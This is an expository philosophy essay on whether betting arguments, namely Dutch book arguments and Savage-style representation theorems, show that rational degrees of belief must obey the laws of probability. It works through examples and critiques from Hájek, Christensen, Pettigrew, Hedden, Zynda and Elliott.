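# Betting Arguments and Belief: Does Acting as if Outcomes Have Probabilities Mean Believing Them?

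## What a betting argument for probability is, and the two ways to read it

A betting argument for probability starts from the choices a rational person would make among gambles or other uncertain options, and uses those choices to assign a number to each possible outcome. These numbers obey the laws of probability, and many philosophers, economists and physicists have treated them as measures of how strongly the person believes, or ought to believe, that each outcome will happen. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the best-known early version in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the 1930s. Such arguments now appear in the theory of knowledge, decision theory, economics and the interpretation of quantum mechanics. People who accept the mathematics still disagree about what it establishes, because drawing a conclusion about beliefs from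 a proof about choices requires a further premise.

### Credence, fair price and utility

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a proposition. Philosophers usually express it as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). *Probabilism* is the view that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. No credence may fall below 0, a logical truth must have credence 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. Someone with credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow should therefore have credence 0.3 that it will not.

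Few people could find a credence like 0.7 by introspection. The classical way to measure it is to offer a bet. Suppose a bet pays 1 dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, and a woman will buy it for 70 cents or less and sell it for 70 cents or more. Seventy cents is her *fair price*, the price at which she is equally willing to buy or sell. Let x be her credence in rain. If she buys at 70 cents, she gains 30 cents if it rains and loses 70 cents if it doesn't, so given her credence the purchase is worth 0.30x − 0.70(1 − x) = x − 0.70 dollars to her. Selling at the same price is worth 0.70 − x. She is equally willing to do either only if the two amounts are equal, which requires x to be 0.70.

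*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a course text on decision theory, compares the procedure to weighing. The bet is the scale, the one-unit stake is the standard kilogram, and the price at which the scale balances reveals the credence. The text later gives up this comparison as a definition of credence, for two reasons.

One problem is that placing a bet can change the belief it was supposed to measure. A man who is almost sure he will buy no bets today should not pay 90 cents for a bet that pays 1 dollar if he buys none, because buying it makes him lose. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) collected many such cases in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*. Some are ordinary. If a stranger who may know more than you offers to bet against rain, the offer is a reason to reconsider how likely rain is.

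The other reason is that people don't value every pound equally. Suppose a person worth £10,000 faces a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would cost £9,000, and can insure against the whole loss for £1,000. The expected loss is only £450, so she would refuse if she valued every pound equally. But buying can be sensible, because a thousand pounds matters far more to someone with little left than to someone with £10,000. The eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm. On that scale (using base 10), going without insurance is worth 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 3 = 3.950, while a certain £9,000 is worth about 3.954, so insurance is slightly better. An observer who treated the purchase as a plain bet in pounds would infer that the buyer thought the chance of disaster was at least 1,000/9,000, or about 11 percent, which is more than double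 her actual credence.

Decision theorists deal with this by replacing money with *utility*, a number for how much a person values a result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, most contemporary theorists tie utility to *preference*, the person's ranking of options, so one result has more utility for her than another if she prefers it. The ranking has to cover uncertain prospects as well as certain ones. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result. Expected utility theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

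The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it. The probability of rain and the walker's ranking of the three results are the same in both cases. The choice changes only because the distances between the utilities are different.

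### From choices to beliefs, and from beliefs to truth

The conclusion of every betting argument is that a rational person's preferences are as if guided by a probability function p. Dutch book arguments reach this conclusion by showing how a bookmaker could take money for certain from someone whose prices break the laws of probability. Representation theorems reach it by proving that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with some probability function.

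People often draw two further inferences, sometimes without noticing. The *belief step* goes from "it is rational to act as if the probability is p" to "it is rational to have credence p". The *truth step* goes from there to the conclusion that this credence is a good guide to what is true, so that a scientist could, for instance, use it to test a theory. On the *pragmatic reading*, a betting argument shows only how it is rational to act, and the belief step does not follow. On the *epistemic reading*, it also shows what it is rational to believe. Someone can accept the epistemic reading without taking the truth step.

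An engineer's decision shows why the belief step is more than a change of wording. Suppose she must decide whether to spend an extra 1 million dollars so that a dam would survive a very rare flood. If the dam failed, the damage downstream would be 1 billion dollars. She thinks the chance of such a flood in the dam's lifetime is 1 percent, so strengthening the dam prevents 10 million dollars of expected damage for 1 million, and she does it. A colleague who thought the flood 90 percent likely would do the same, as would anyone whose credence was above one in a thousand, so an observer could not tell from the decision which of these credences she held. An observer who mistakenly believed that the valley was empty, and that a failure would cost only 2 million dollars, would conclude that she thought the flood more likely than not.

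We can learn more by asking her to make more choices. If we offer her a 1-dollar bet on the flood, she will price it at about a cent, which immediately shows how she differs from her colleague. This is why serious betting arguments use a whole pattern of preferences instead of a single decision. But the pattern doesn't show which part of it is due to belief and which to value. Someone still has to make that division and then claim that it matches what is going on in the person.

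The truth step raises a different worry. Suppose two weather models give rain tomorrow probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, and a forecaster has equal credence in both. If it rains, the usual rule is to multiply her credence in each model by the probability it gave to rain, then rescale the results so they sum to 1. Her credence in the first model rises from 0.5 to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78. Evidence counts for or against a theory in this way, and the rule makes sense only if 0.7 expresses how strongly she is entitled to expect rain if the first model is correct.

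The laws of probability don't guarantee that connection to the weather. A traveller in the middle of the Sahara who prices a 1-dollar bet on rain at 99 cents and a bet against it at 1 cent obeys all of them, and no bookmaker can make him lose for certain by combining the two bets, even though his prices are absurd. Rabinowicz and Eriksson make a related point about belief in general. They suggest defining beliefs by a double role, as "truth-trackers and guides of behaviour", and object that equating a credence with a betting rate leaves out the first role. In ordinary life the two roles support each other, since a person who wants to win bets on rain does well to have credences that respond to signs of rain. That makes the truth step somewhat plausible in ordinary cases, but the support comes from how the credences were formed, so the argument needs that as an extra premise.

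### A descriptive question and a normative one

Discussions of the belief step often merge two questions. The descriptive question is whether a person who acts as if an outcome has probability p thereby believes to degree p that it will occur. The normative question is whether the rationality of acting this way makes that degree of belief rational too.

On the descriptive question, Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that even if a theorist can represent someone as having certain credences and maximising expected utility, it does not follow that she has those credences or makes decisions that way. Similarly, a customer can predict what a cash machine will do by representing it as a human teller who never tires, but there is no teller inside. Zynda agrees that being representable as having subjective probabilities is not necessarily the same as having them.

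The size of the gap between acting as if outcomes have probabilities and believing that they do depends on what a credence is. Behaviourists about credence hold that having one is nothing more than being disposed to act in certain ways, so on their view there is no gap. Functionalists take a credence to be whatever state plays a certain role in thought and action, which can leave some gap. Realists take credences to be psychological states that help to cause preferences, which leaves a larger one.

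*Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) gives a reason to doubt that a yes to the descriptive question implies a yes to the normative one. Suppose psychologists discovered that only people with paranoid delusions had perfectly consistent preferences. Consistent preferences would then be reliable evidence of delusion. But even if a rational person ought to have consistent preferences, it would not follow that a rational person ought to be deluded. So a mere regularity between how people choose and what they believe, however well confirmed, cannot turn a norm for choosing into a norm for believing. That would require a closer connection between choice and belief.

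Betting arguments may also concern the wrong kind of rationality. If someone offers you a million pounds to believe that the moon is made of cheese, the belief would be very useful to have. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this case to distinguish practically useful beliefs from epistemically rational ones, which are supported by evidence. Betting arguments appeal to gains and losses, so one might suspect that they show only that a belief is useful, and that their defenders mistake this for epistemic rationality. Meacham and Weisberg find a similar mistake in arguments from rational preference. If our preferences ought to obey the axioms, the most that seems to follow is that we ought to be representable as maximising expected utility, which is weaker than actually maximising it. In their example, Jones wants nothing more than to drink the old whisky in front of him, but pours it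 down the sink. He meets the weaker standard as long as some puritan with quite different desires would have acted the same way throughout.

Christensen denies that preferences define credences, or that the two always match, but he defends a link between them for ideally rational people. He proposes that such a person prefers a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A exactly when B is more probable for her than A. This principle is well chosen given the engineer example, because the prize is the same on both sides and so a difference in stakes cannot explain the preference. But it needs a prize that is worth the same whichever proposition is true, and many prizes are not. A bathing suit, for example, is worth more if the outing is to the beach. Christensen also grants that his argument is more modest than the traditional one, because it does not derive a norm for belief from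 norms for preference alone. It also takes the link between belief and preference as a premise.

### What depends on the belief step

Probabilism is a claim about belief, but Christensen points out that the most prominent arguments for it rely on preferences. If the step from preferences to beliefs fails, those arguments alone cannot show that beliefs should follow the laws of probability. They would still be useful for setting prices, which might be all an insurer or a bookmaker needs. But a philosopher who wanted to know whether it is irrational to be 60 percent confident of rain and also 60 percent confident of no rain would need either a separate defence of the link between credence and choice or an argument that doesn't involve choice.

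In physics, the step from acting as if outcomes have probabilities to believing that they do bears on whether experiments support a theory. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to Hugh Everett in 1957, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Several of its defenders have tried to prove that a rational person who accepted this would choose as if each outcome had the probability that quantum mechanics ordinarily assigns to it. Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, replies that such proofs could at best show it rational to act as if one had credences matching those probabilities, and that without some form of behaviourism this does not make it rational to have them. Adlam also argues that, even if behaviourism is granted, the proofs give no reason to think that these credences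 are rational because they lead to true beliefs, which are the whole point of testing a theory.

*Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* defends the opposite hope. It proposes that a single claim about how a rational person cares about her future selves in the different branches would solve two seemingly separate problems: how to act if many-worlds is true, and whether to believe it.

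## A bettor who can be made to lose for certain

Someone who is 60 percent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 percent confident that it won't seems to have made a mistake. The Dutch book argument is the best-known attempt to prove it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. The argument claims that anyone whose credences break the laws of probability will find such a set acceptable. The origin of the name is uncertain. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek mentions a tale about canny Dutch merchants of the seventeenth century but thinks it speculative.

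### The loss and the theorem behind it

A bookmaker offers a bettor, Ruth, one bet that pays 1 dollar if it rains and another that pays 1 dollar if it doesn't. Her credence in each outcome is 0.6, so on the usual way of pricing bets 60 cents is a fair price for either, and she buys both for 1.20 dollars. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so she gets 1 dollar back and loses 20 cents whether it rains or not. The bookmaker only needs to know her prices to arrange this.

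Ruth's loss is an instance of the Dutch book theorem, which says that if a set of fair prices breaks any of the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices loses money for certain. The proof constructs such bets for each law. A person whose price for a bet is below zero will pay someone to take a ticket that might also win that person a dollar. A person who prices a bet on a logical truth at less than a dollar will sell it and then owe a dollar. If P and Q cannot both be true, but a person's price for a bet on "P or Q" differs from the sum of her prices for P and for Q, the bookmaker buys whichever is cheaper from her, the single bet or the pair, and sells her the other. The payouts cancel and he keeps the difference. Ruth must break at least one of these laws, because "rain or no rain" is a logical truth and should be priced at a dollar, but her prices for rain and for no rain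 add up to $1.20.

Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices loses for certain. Suppose Ruth's neighbour has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, and bets at those prices. If she buys *a* bets on rain and *b* bets on no rain (a negative number means selling), she gains 0.4(*a* − *b*) dollars if it rains and −0.6(*a* − *b*) if it doesn't. If she would lose in one case, she would gain in the other.

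People who present the argument often leave out the converse, but the argument is useless without it. As Hájek points out, the fact that everyone who breaks a rule will eventually die is no reason to obey it, because those who obey it will die too.

### What the argument has to assume

The theorem and its converse are about prices. To get from them to a verdict on Ruth's credences, a defender needs all of the following, which expand slightly on Hájek's numbered version:

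1. Ruth's credences match her fair prices, so that a credence of 0.6 goes with a price of 60 cents.
2. A price that she finds fair for a bet by itself is still fair when she holds other bets.
3. Prices that break the laws of probability expose her to a sure loss, and prices that obey them do not.
4. Anyone whose prices expose her to a sure loss is irrational.
5. The irrationality lies in her beliefs, and not only in the way she handles money.

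Only the claim about exposure is a theorem. The assumption that fair bets stay fair in combination, which Hájek calls the package principle, fails in ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* has the example of a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus. He might be willing to risk 2 dollars on either of two bets alone but refuse to risk all 4 on both, because he might then have to walk home.

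The standard remedy is to imagine bets with stakes in utility instead of money. Hájek doubts that this helps much, because utility is usually defined through a representation theorem, which already provides an argument for probabilism and makes the Dutch book argument unnecessary.

### The same bettor can win for certain

Ruth will also sell at her fair price. Suppose a bookmaker buys both bets from her at 60 cents each. She collects 1.20 dollars, pays out 1 dollar on whichever bet wins, and is 20 cents better off whatever the weather. Hájek bases what he calls a "Czech Book Argument" on such cases. If your prices violate the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices is certain to make you money, and otherwise none is. By the same reasoning, a rational person ought to violate those laws.

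Hájek also offers a repair. The original argument covers only bets at exactly the bettor's fair price, but someone who thinks 60 cents is fair would be happier still to buy at 50, so the argument should cover every bet that the bettor finds fair or favourable. Ruth's neighbour will then sell both bets at 60 cents each, because she thinks the bet on rain is worth 60 cents and the bet on no rain only 40, and she makes the same 20 cents that Ruth made. She won't buy both at that price, whereas Ruth will buy both or sell both. No collection of bets that the neighbour accepts can lose for certain, because each bet has an expected value of zero or more by her own credences, and a sure loss would have a negative expected value.

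The repair answers the parity argument, because the neighbour gives up no sure gain by obeying the laws of probability and is protected from the sure loss. But it doesn't show that Ruth is worse off. Whether she ends the day 20 cents up or 20 cents down depends on whom she meets, and if she met mostly confused bookmakers, she would do very well with her credences. The claim that exposure to a sure loss is irrational still needs support.

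### A loss she can refuse

Ruth may never meet a bookmaker who knows her prices, and if she does, she can refuse to bet. Hájek compares the threat of a Dutch book to the possibility of a painful death in Venice. You face that possibility only if you go to Venice, but this is hardly a reason to stay away, because whether you should go depends on how likely such a death is and what else Venice has to offer.

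In 1976, Jackson and Pargetter tried to block this escape by starting from forced betting, in which a person must post prices and an opponent then picks the stakes and the side. Even there, good prices and reasonable credences can differ. Suppose Ruth must post a price on a mathematical claim. She knows it is either provable or refutable, but has no idea which. If she posts 50 cents, an opponent who knows the answer will beat her for certain. If she posts a dollar, she loses nothing if the claim is true. The extreme price may be shrewder, but half-confidence fits her evidence better.

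A sure loss doesn't always point to a mistake, either. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* shows how much depends on what "sure" means. George Orwell was Eric Blair, and on the standard philosophical account they are the same man in every possible world, so a bet that they were two different people loses in every possible world. But a reader who has never come across the pen name can reasonably be unsure. A defender can reply that a loss counts as sure only if it follows from logic alone, and this one doesn't. The paper considers several such readings of "sure" and concludes that none of them lets the theorem justify a norm of rationality.

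Christensen gave the sharpest version of the objection in 1991. If Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone whose credences broke the laws of probability, breaking them would be foolish, but only in the practical sense in which it is wise to believe the moon is made of cheese if you are paid a million pounds to believe it. He also pointed out that a husband and wife can be open to a Dutch book together. If he has credence 0.6 in rain and she has credence 0.6 in no rain, a bookmaker can sell each of them a bet, and their household loses 20 cents for certain. The couple lose as much as Ruth does, but they only disagree about the weather, so whatever is wrong with Ruth has to do with one person holding both opinions at once.

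### Two prices for one dollar

Many defenders of the argument accept all this and say that the loss only illustrates a deeper fault. Ramsey wrote that someone who broke the laws of probability would make choices that depended on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt built on that remark. A bet on rain and a bet on no rain together amount to a dollar, but Ruth values them at 1.20 when they come as two bets and at 1 when they come as a dollar bill. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". On this view, the fault is in her valuations and would be there even if nobody offered her a bet.

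This is an improvement, but it doesn't cover every breach of the laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because she hasn't heard about the proof. If the laws cover all necessary truths, she breaks them, yet she need not have put two values on the same thing. Ruth's case also depends on the package principle, since she values the pair at 1.20 only if two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values.

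Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, objects that Skyrms's reading puts the fault in the wrong place. If someone is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, it is odd to say that his mistake is in his preferences. That would be plausible only if having a credence partly meant having certain preferences, as it did for de Finetti, who defined credence in terms of betting.

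Christensen argues that a defender of probabilism is badly placed to accept such a definition. Probabilism is interesting as a norm only because people can fail to connect their beliefs properly, for instance by being very confident of rain without being at least as confident of rain or snow. But if a strong belief can exist without the other beliefs that ought to go with it, it seems it could also exist without the preferences that ought to go with it.

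Howson and Urbach tried to avoid relying on preferences by tying credence to a judgement about fair prices. On their account, a person with credence 0.6 in rain regards 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. Ruth then regards several prices as fair when they cannot all be fair, much as someone with inconsistent beliefs accepts propositions that cannot all be true. But a person can have a credence without the matching judgement. She may not have the concept of a fair bet. Or she may be half-confident of the mathematical claim and know that 50 cents is not the fair price for a bet on it, since the fair price is either a dollar or nothing.

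Christensen's "de-pragmatized" version weakens the link further. He proposes that a credence of 0.6 *sanctions* a price of 60 cents as fair, meaning that, other things being equal, someone with that credence ought to judge the price fair, whether or not she does and whether or not she would bet. He also needs two intuitions. The first is that something is wrong with a set of prices if someone who knows nothing about the weather can work out in advance how to use them to inflict a sure loss. The second is that if a single set of beliefs sanctions all of those prices, something is wrong with the beliefs. He thinks this supports probabilism by showing that it fits our other intuitions about rationality, but says it is not a knock-down proof.

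### Maher's charge and Weatherson's reply

Patrick Maher objected in 1997 that Christensen's argument begs the question. Ruth's credences may sanction paying 60 cents for the bet on rain and 60 cents for the bet on no rain. To conclude that they also sanction the losing pair, Christensen must assume that two prices that are fair separately are also fair together. Maher argues that this assumption amounts to the law that credences in incompatible propositions add up, which is part of what Christensen set out to establish.

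Weatherson (1999), in *Begging the Question and Bayesians*, agrees, and explains who would reject the premise and why. In Dempster and Shafer's theory of evidence, a person who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather may have credence 0 in rain, credence 0 in no rain, and credence 1 that one or the other will happen. Someone with a little evidence on each side may have credence 0.3 in each. Suppose he owns one ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and another that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If he sold each for 30 cents, he would lose 40 cents for certain. But tickets can be complementary goods, as a compact disc is worth more to someone who has a player. Both tickets together are worth a dollar to him and the no-rain ticket alone is worth 30 cents, so he will want 70 cents for the rain ticket. Once he has sold it, he will sell the other for 30 cents, which brings his total to exactly a dollar.

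Ruth can use this reply too. Once she has bought the bet on rain, which is worth 60 cents to her, buying the bet on no rain would guarantee her a dollar. The second bet therefore adds only 40 cents, and she should refuse to pay 60 for it. Dempster and Shafer wouldn't defend her credences, since on their theory the credences in a proposition and its negation never add up to more than 1, but she can avoid the loss without their theory.

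Christensen's revised version of 2004 considers only "simple agents", who value nothing but money and value every dollar equally. This excludes the man with the bus fare but not the man with the tickets, who can also value every dollar equally. His tickets are complementary because of how he treats uncertainty.

Maher preferred an argument from axioms about preference, and Weatherson turns the same charge on him. To defend one of the axioms, Maher recasts a single choice between gambles as a choice made in stages and assumes that nothing of value changes. That assumption may fail for someone who denies that credences add up, because she consults her credence in "red or black" in the single choice, but her separate credences in red and in black in the staged one. Weatherson thinks such a defence might still persuade people who have no settled view, but won't move a sceptic. I think the same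 is true of the Dutch book argument.

### How a credence has to bear on a price

The argument so far has relied, without much scrutiny, on the premise that credences match prices. Pettigrew examines this premise in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019). Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in rain. The premise could mean that she necessarily pays anything under 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, that she is likely to, or that she ought to. Pettigrew considers six interpretations and argues that none of them makes the premise true while also making the sure loss a reason to condemn the credences.

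If the link between credences and bets is necessary, whether by the nature of credence or by a law of nature, the loss counts heavily against the bettor's credences, but the premise is false for the reason Christensen gave. If the link is only very likely to hold, the premise is plausible, but the loss counts less against the credences. Pettigrew imagines a person with credence 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which is true. If each credence has an independent 99 percent chance of producing the matching bet, the chance that the person makes all 1,000 bets is less than 1 in 20,000.

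That doesn't help Ruth much, since her two bets would still go through 98 percent of the time. But Pettigrew's other point applies to her. Suppose that falling in love made a man very likely to eat nothing but mud and leaves for a week. We would blame his response to love, not the love itself. Similarly, Ruth's mistake might lie in how she responds to her credences.

Pettigrew replies that the argument defeats itself if it treats paying 60 cents as the right response to a credence of 0.6. If the argument succeeds, Ruth's credences are irrational, so rationality requires her to correct them, and the corrected credences won't require her to buy both bets. The same problem arises if her credences merely permit the purchases. If they give her only some reason to buy, which other reasons can outweigh, then the loss no longer shows that her credences are irrational. For example, a belief that a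 car is two years old is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and a belief that it has done 200,000 miles is a reason to sell it for £500. Someone who acted on each in turn would lose £4,500, but there is nothing wrong with having both beliefs.

The charge of self-defeat is the weakest part of this. Pettigrew's own formula places the requirement on the whole conditional: it ought to be that *if* Ruth has credence 0.6, she pays the price. She can satisfy that by giving up the credence. As long as she keeps both credences, she either refuses a price she ought to pay or accepts a sure loss, and she goes wrong either way. So a norm on the combination of credence and price could support the argument, provided it applies to people like Ruth, whose credences break the laws of probability.

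Brian Hedden doubts that Ruth's credences, 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, would lead her to accept bets that together lose for certain. The normal way to evaluate a bet is to weight each result by one's credence in it. If Ruth pays *x* dollars for a bet that returns 1 dollar if it rains, her expected gain is 0.6(1 − *x*) − 0.6*x*, or 0.6 − 1.2*x*, which is positive only when *x* is below 0.50. She should therefore pay at most 50 cents for each bet and 1 dollar for the pair, so nobody can make her lose for certain. The familiar calculation, on which a credence of 0.6 makes 60 cents the fair price, weights the loss by 0.4. It assumes that her credence in no rain is 1 minus her credence in rain, but her credence in no rain is 0.6.

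Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, grants that Hedden's rule is sometimes the more sensible one. Someone with credence 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation would be foolish to risk £98 to win £2. But Hedden's rule can also be badly wrong. Suppose Dima has credence 0.01 in rain and credence 0 in no rain. The rule gives the possible loss no weight, so under it she should pay any price below the full stake for a bet on rain, despite her credence of only 0.01 that she will win.

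Pettigrew suggests that people with such credences may follow either rule, and that credences are irrational if they even permit a sure loss. The argument against Ruth then works if it is at least permissible for her to pay 60 cents, which a follower of Hedden will deny. Pettigrew's alternative requires prices to match credences only in a few very limited cases, and combines this requirement with expected utility to argue for probabilism without a bookmaker.

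The belief step in the Dutch book argument therefore rests on the premise that links credence to price. Without that premise, as Hájek says, results about rational prices are only results about prices. A reliable tendency to bet in line with one's credences is too weak a link, and defining credence as betting behaviour is stronger than necessary. The argument requires the norm that a rational person with credence *p* in a proposition values a 1-dollar bet on it at *p* dollars, whatever her credence in its negation and whatever other bets she holds. Without the clause about the negation, Ruth may price each bet at 50 cents. Without the clause about other bets, she may pay 60 cents for the first and only 40 for the second. Anyone who accepts the full norm has a good reason to think Ruth's credences defective, but someone who seriously doubts that credences in rain and no rain must add up to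 1 still has no independent reason to accept the norm.

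## One set of preferences, several possible degrees of belief

The Dutch book argument depends on a premise about how a credence determines a price. Representation theorems appear to avoid this premise, because they start from a person's preferences among uncertain options and derive the credences and utilities together. The best-known theorem is in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by the American statistician Leonard Savage.

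### Savage's theorem

In Savage's framework, a *state* is a way the world might turn out, detailed enough to settle everything that matters to the choice. An *event*, such as rain tomorrow, is a set of states. A *consequence* is what the person ends up with, and an *act* assigns a consequence to each state.

Suppose Clara has a market stall and room in her van for either umbrellas or sun hats. If she takes umbrellas, she will earn 100 dollars if it rains and 20 if it doesn't. If she takes hats, she will earn 20 dollars if it rains and 150 if it doesn't. Savage assumes that she has preferences among all the ways of assigning earnings to rain and no rain, including ones that nobody will ever offer her, such as 150 dollars whether or not it rains.

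He then requires her preferences to obey seven axioms. She must be able to compare any two acts, and if she prefers one act to a second and the second to a third, she must prefer the first to the third. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the *sure-thing principle* requires that her preference between them not depend on what that outcome is. For example, if two plans would both earn her 20 dollars on a dry day, her preference between them must not change when we replace the 20 dollars with 150 in both.

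Two more axioms keep her tastes separate from the weather. If she prefers a certain 100 dollars to a certain 20, she must also prefer a plan that pays 100 on wet days to one that pays 20 on wet days and is otherwise identical, unless she regards rain as impossible. And if she would rather bet on rain than on no rain when the prize is 100 dollars, she must make the same choice for any other prize.

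The remaining axioms are more technical. Clara can't be indifferent among all consequences. We must be able to divide the world into events so improbable that changing an act's consequence on any one of them would not reverse a given preference. A last axiom extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Some people's preferences fit no probability at all, but Clara's obey every axiom.

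The axiom about prizes lets us derive probabilities from preferences. Savage counts rain as more probable for Clara than no rain if she would rather stake a prize on rain. We can turn such comparisons into numbers by adding a draw from ten numbered tickets, where she is indifferent about which ticket she stakes the prize on. If she is also indifferent between staking it on rain and staking it on tickets 1 to 7, the probability of rain for her is 0.7. The axiom about improbable events lets us divide the possibilities as finely as we like, so the method works for other events too.

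Clara's probabilities are 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain. Suppose she also values every dollar equally, so we can give her one unit of utility for every ten dollars. The expected utility of umbrellas is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and that of hats is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 15 = 5.9, so she takes the umbrellas.

Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey the axioms, exactly one probability function can be paired with a utility function so that ranking acts by expected utility matches her preferences. The utility function is also unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

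The words "exactly one" can mislead, because such results hold only relative to a decision rule and to assumptions about its inputs, as Elliott (2017) stresses in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*. Savage showed that only one *probability* function fits Clara's preferences if she maximises expected utility and if 100 dollars has the same utility for her in rain as in sunshine. Elliott also points out that the theorem assigns probabilities only to events. It yields no credence that Clara will take the umbrellas or come home with 100 dollars, although she surely has opinions about both. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to show that all of a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability.

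### Other credences that fit

Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that credences can break the laws of probability and still fit the same preferences if we don't insist on expected utility. The standard example converts each probability p into a credence c = 9p + 1, so an impossible event has credence 1 and a certain one has credence 10. Clara's credences are then 7.3 in rain and 3.7 in no rain, which add up to 11 although she is certain that one or the other will happen.

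The ordinary rule gives inconsistent results with these numbers. A plan that earns 50 dollars whatever the weather has utility 5. If Clara treats "rain or no rain" as a single event, the rule values the plan at 10 × 5 = 50, but if she treats them as two events, it gives 7.3 × 5 + 3.7 × 5 = 55. So the rule has to change. For each event, she must multiply the utility by the credence and subtract the utility once before adding the results. The plan is then worth 45 either way.

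By the new rule, umbrellas are worth (7.3 × 10 − 10) + (3.7 × 2 − 2) = 63 + 5.4 = 68.4, and hats are worth (7.3 × 2 − 2) + (3.7 × 15 − 15) = 12.6 + 40.5 = 53.1. These are nine times the old values of 7.6 and 5.9. The new rule also multiplies the value of every other act by nine, so Clara's preferences do not change.

The *state-dependent* rival is harder to dismiss as a strange choice of scale, because its credences are ordinary probabilities. Suppose Clara thinks rain and no rain equally likely, but money matters more to her on wet days, perhaps because she has to take a taxi home. If it rains, every utility is 1.4 times what it was, and if it doesn't, every utility is 0.6 times what it was. Umbrellas are now worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 7.6, and hats are worth 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.9.

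Any credence in rain strictly between 0 and 1 fits Clara's choices if her utilities are adjusted to match. She could think that rain has a 1 percent chance and make all the same choices if a dollar were worth 70 times as much to her on a wet day and about 0.3 times as much on a dry one.

Offering her bets doesn't reveal her credences. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.5, and a dollar has a utility of 1.4 to her if it rains and 0.6 if it doesn't. A ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. She pays for the ticket whether or not it rains, so each dollar of its price lowers her expected utility by 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1. Her fair price is therefore 70 cents, although her credence is 0.5.

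Clara's response to evidence doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. If her credences are 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in dry weather, the forecast raises her odds on rain from 7:3 to 14:3. If her credences are 0.5 and 0.5, it raises her odds only to 2:1, but she also weights wet-day money by 1.4 and dry-day money by 0.6, so she chooses as if the odds were 2.8:0.6, which is also 14:3. Both descriptions therefore predict all the same choices before and after the forecast, even though they differ on how strongly she expects rain.

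Savage's axioms about tastes and weather allow the state-dependent description, because they require only that Clara *rank* consequences in the same way in all weathers. She does, since 100 dollars is better than 20 on any day. The economist Edi Karni, in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, attributes the uniqueness of Savage's probabilities to a convention that an act with the same consequence in every state also has the same utility in every state, and no choice could refute that convention. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, worked within Savage's framework but let utilities vary with events, and the probabilities were no longer unique. They then offered an economic reason for treating one set as the person's own, but this is the theorist's decision, and her preferences do not force it.

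Clara's credences could also be 10 to the power p, or about 5.01 in rain and 2.00 in no rain. These multiply to 10, whereas probabilities add to 1. She would then evaluate an act by raising each credence to the power of the matching utility and multiplying the results. Umbrellas come to 10 to the power 7.6, about 40 million, and hats to 10 to the power 5.9, about 800,000.

*Rank-dependent* theories, by contrast, add an attitude to risk. The person starts with the utility of the worst result, since she is sure to do at least that well, and adds each improvement, weighted by a function of her credence that she will do at least that well. Suppose Clara has credence 0.49 in rain and 0.09 in no rain, and the function is the square root. Umbrellas guarantee her 2 and offer 8 more if it rains, so they are worth 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.6. Hats guarantee her 2 and offer 13 more if it stays dry, so they are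 worth 2 + 0.3 × 13 = 5.9. On this description, she has little confidence in either kind of weather but is bold in acting on the confidence she has.

### Different minds or different notation

In a recent draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott asks which of these descriptions attribute a different psychology to Clara and which express the same psychology in different notation. Constructivists take preferences as basic and treat probabilities as a convenient summary of them. Since all the descriptions summarise the same preferences, constructivists see no real difference between them. Realists, who think that credences help to cause preferences, have to say which differences between the numbers reflect differences in psychology, and Elliott distinguishes three ways of doing so.

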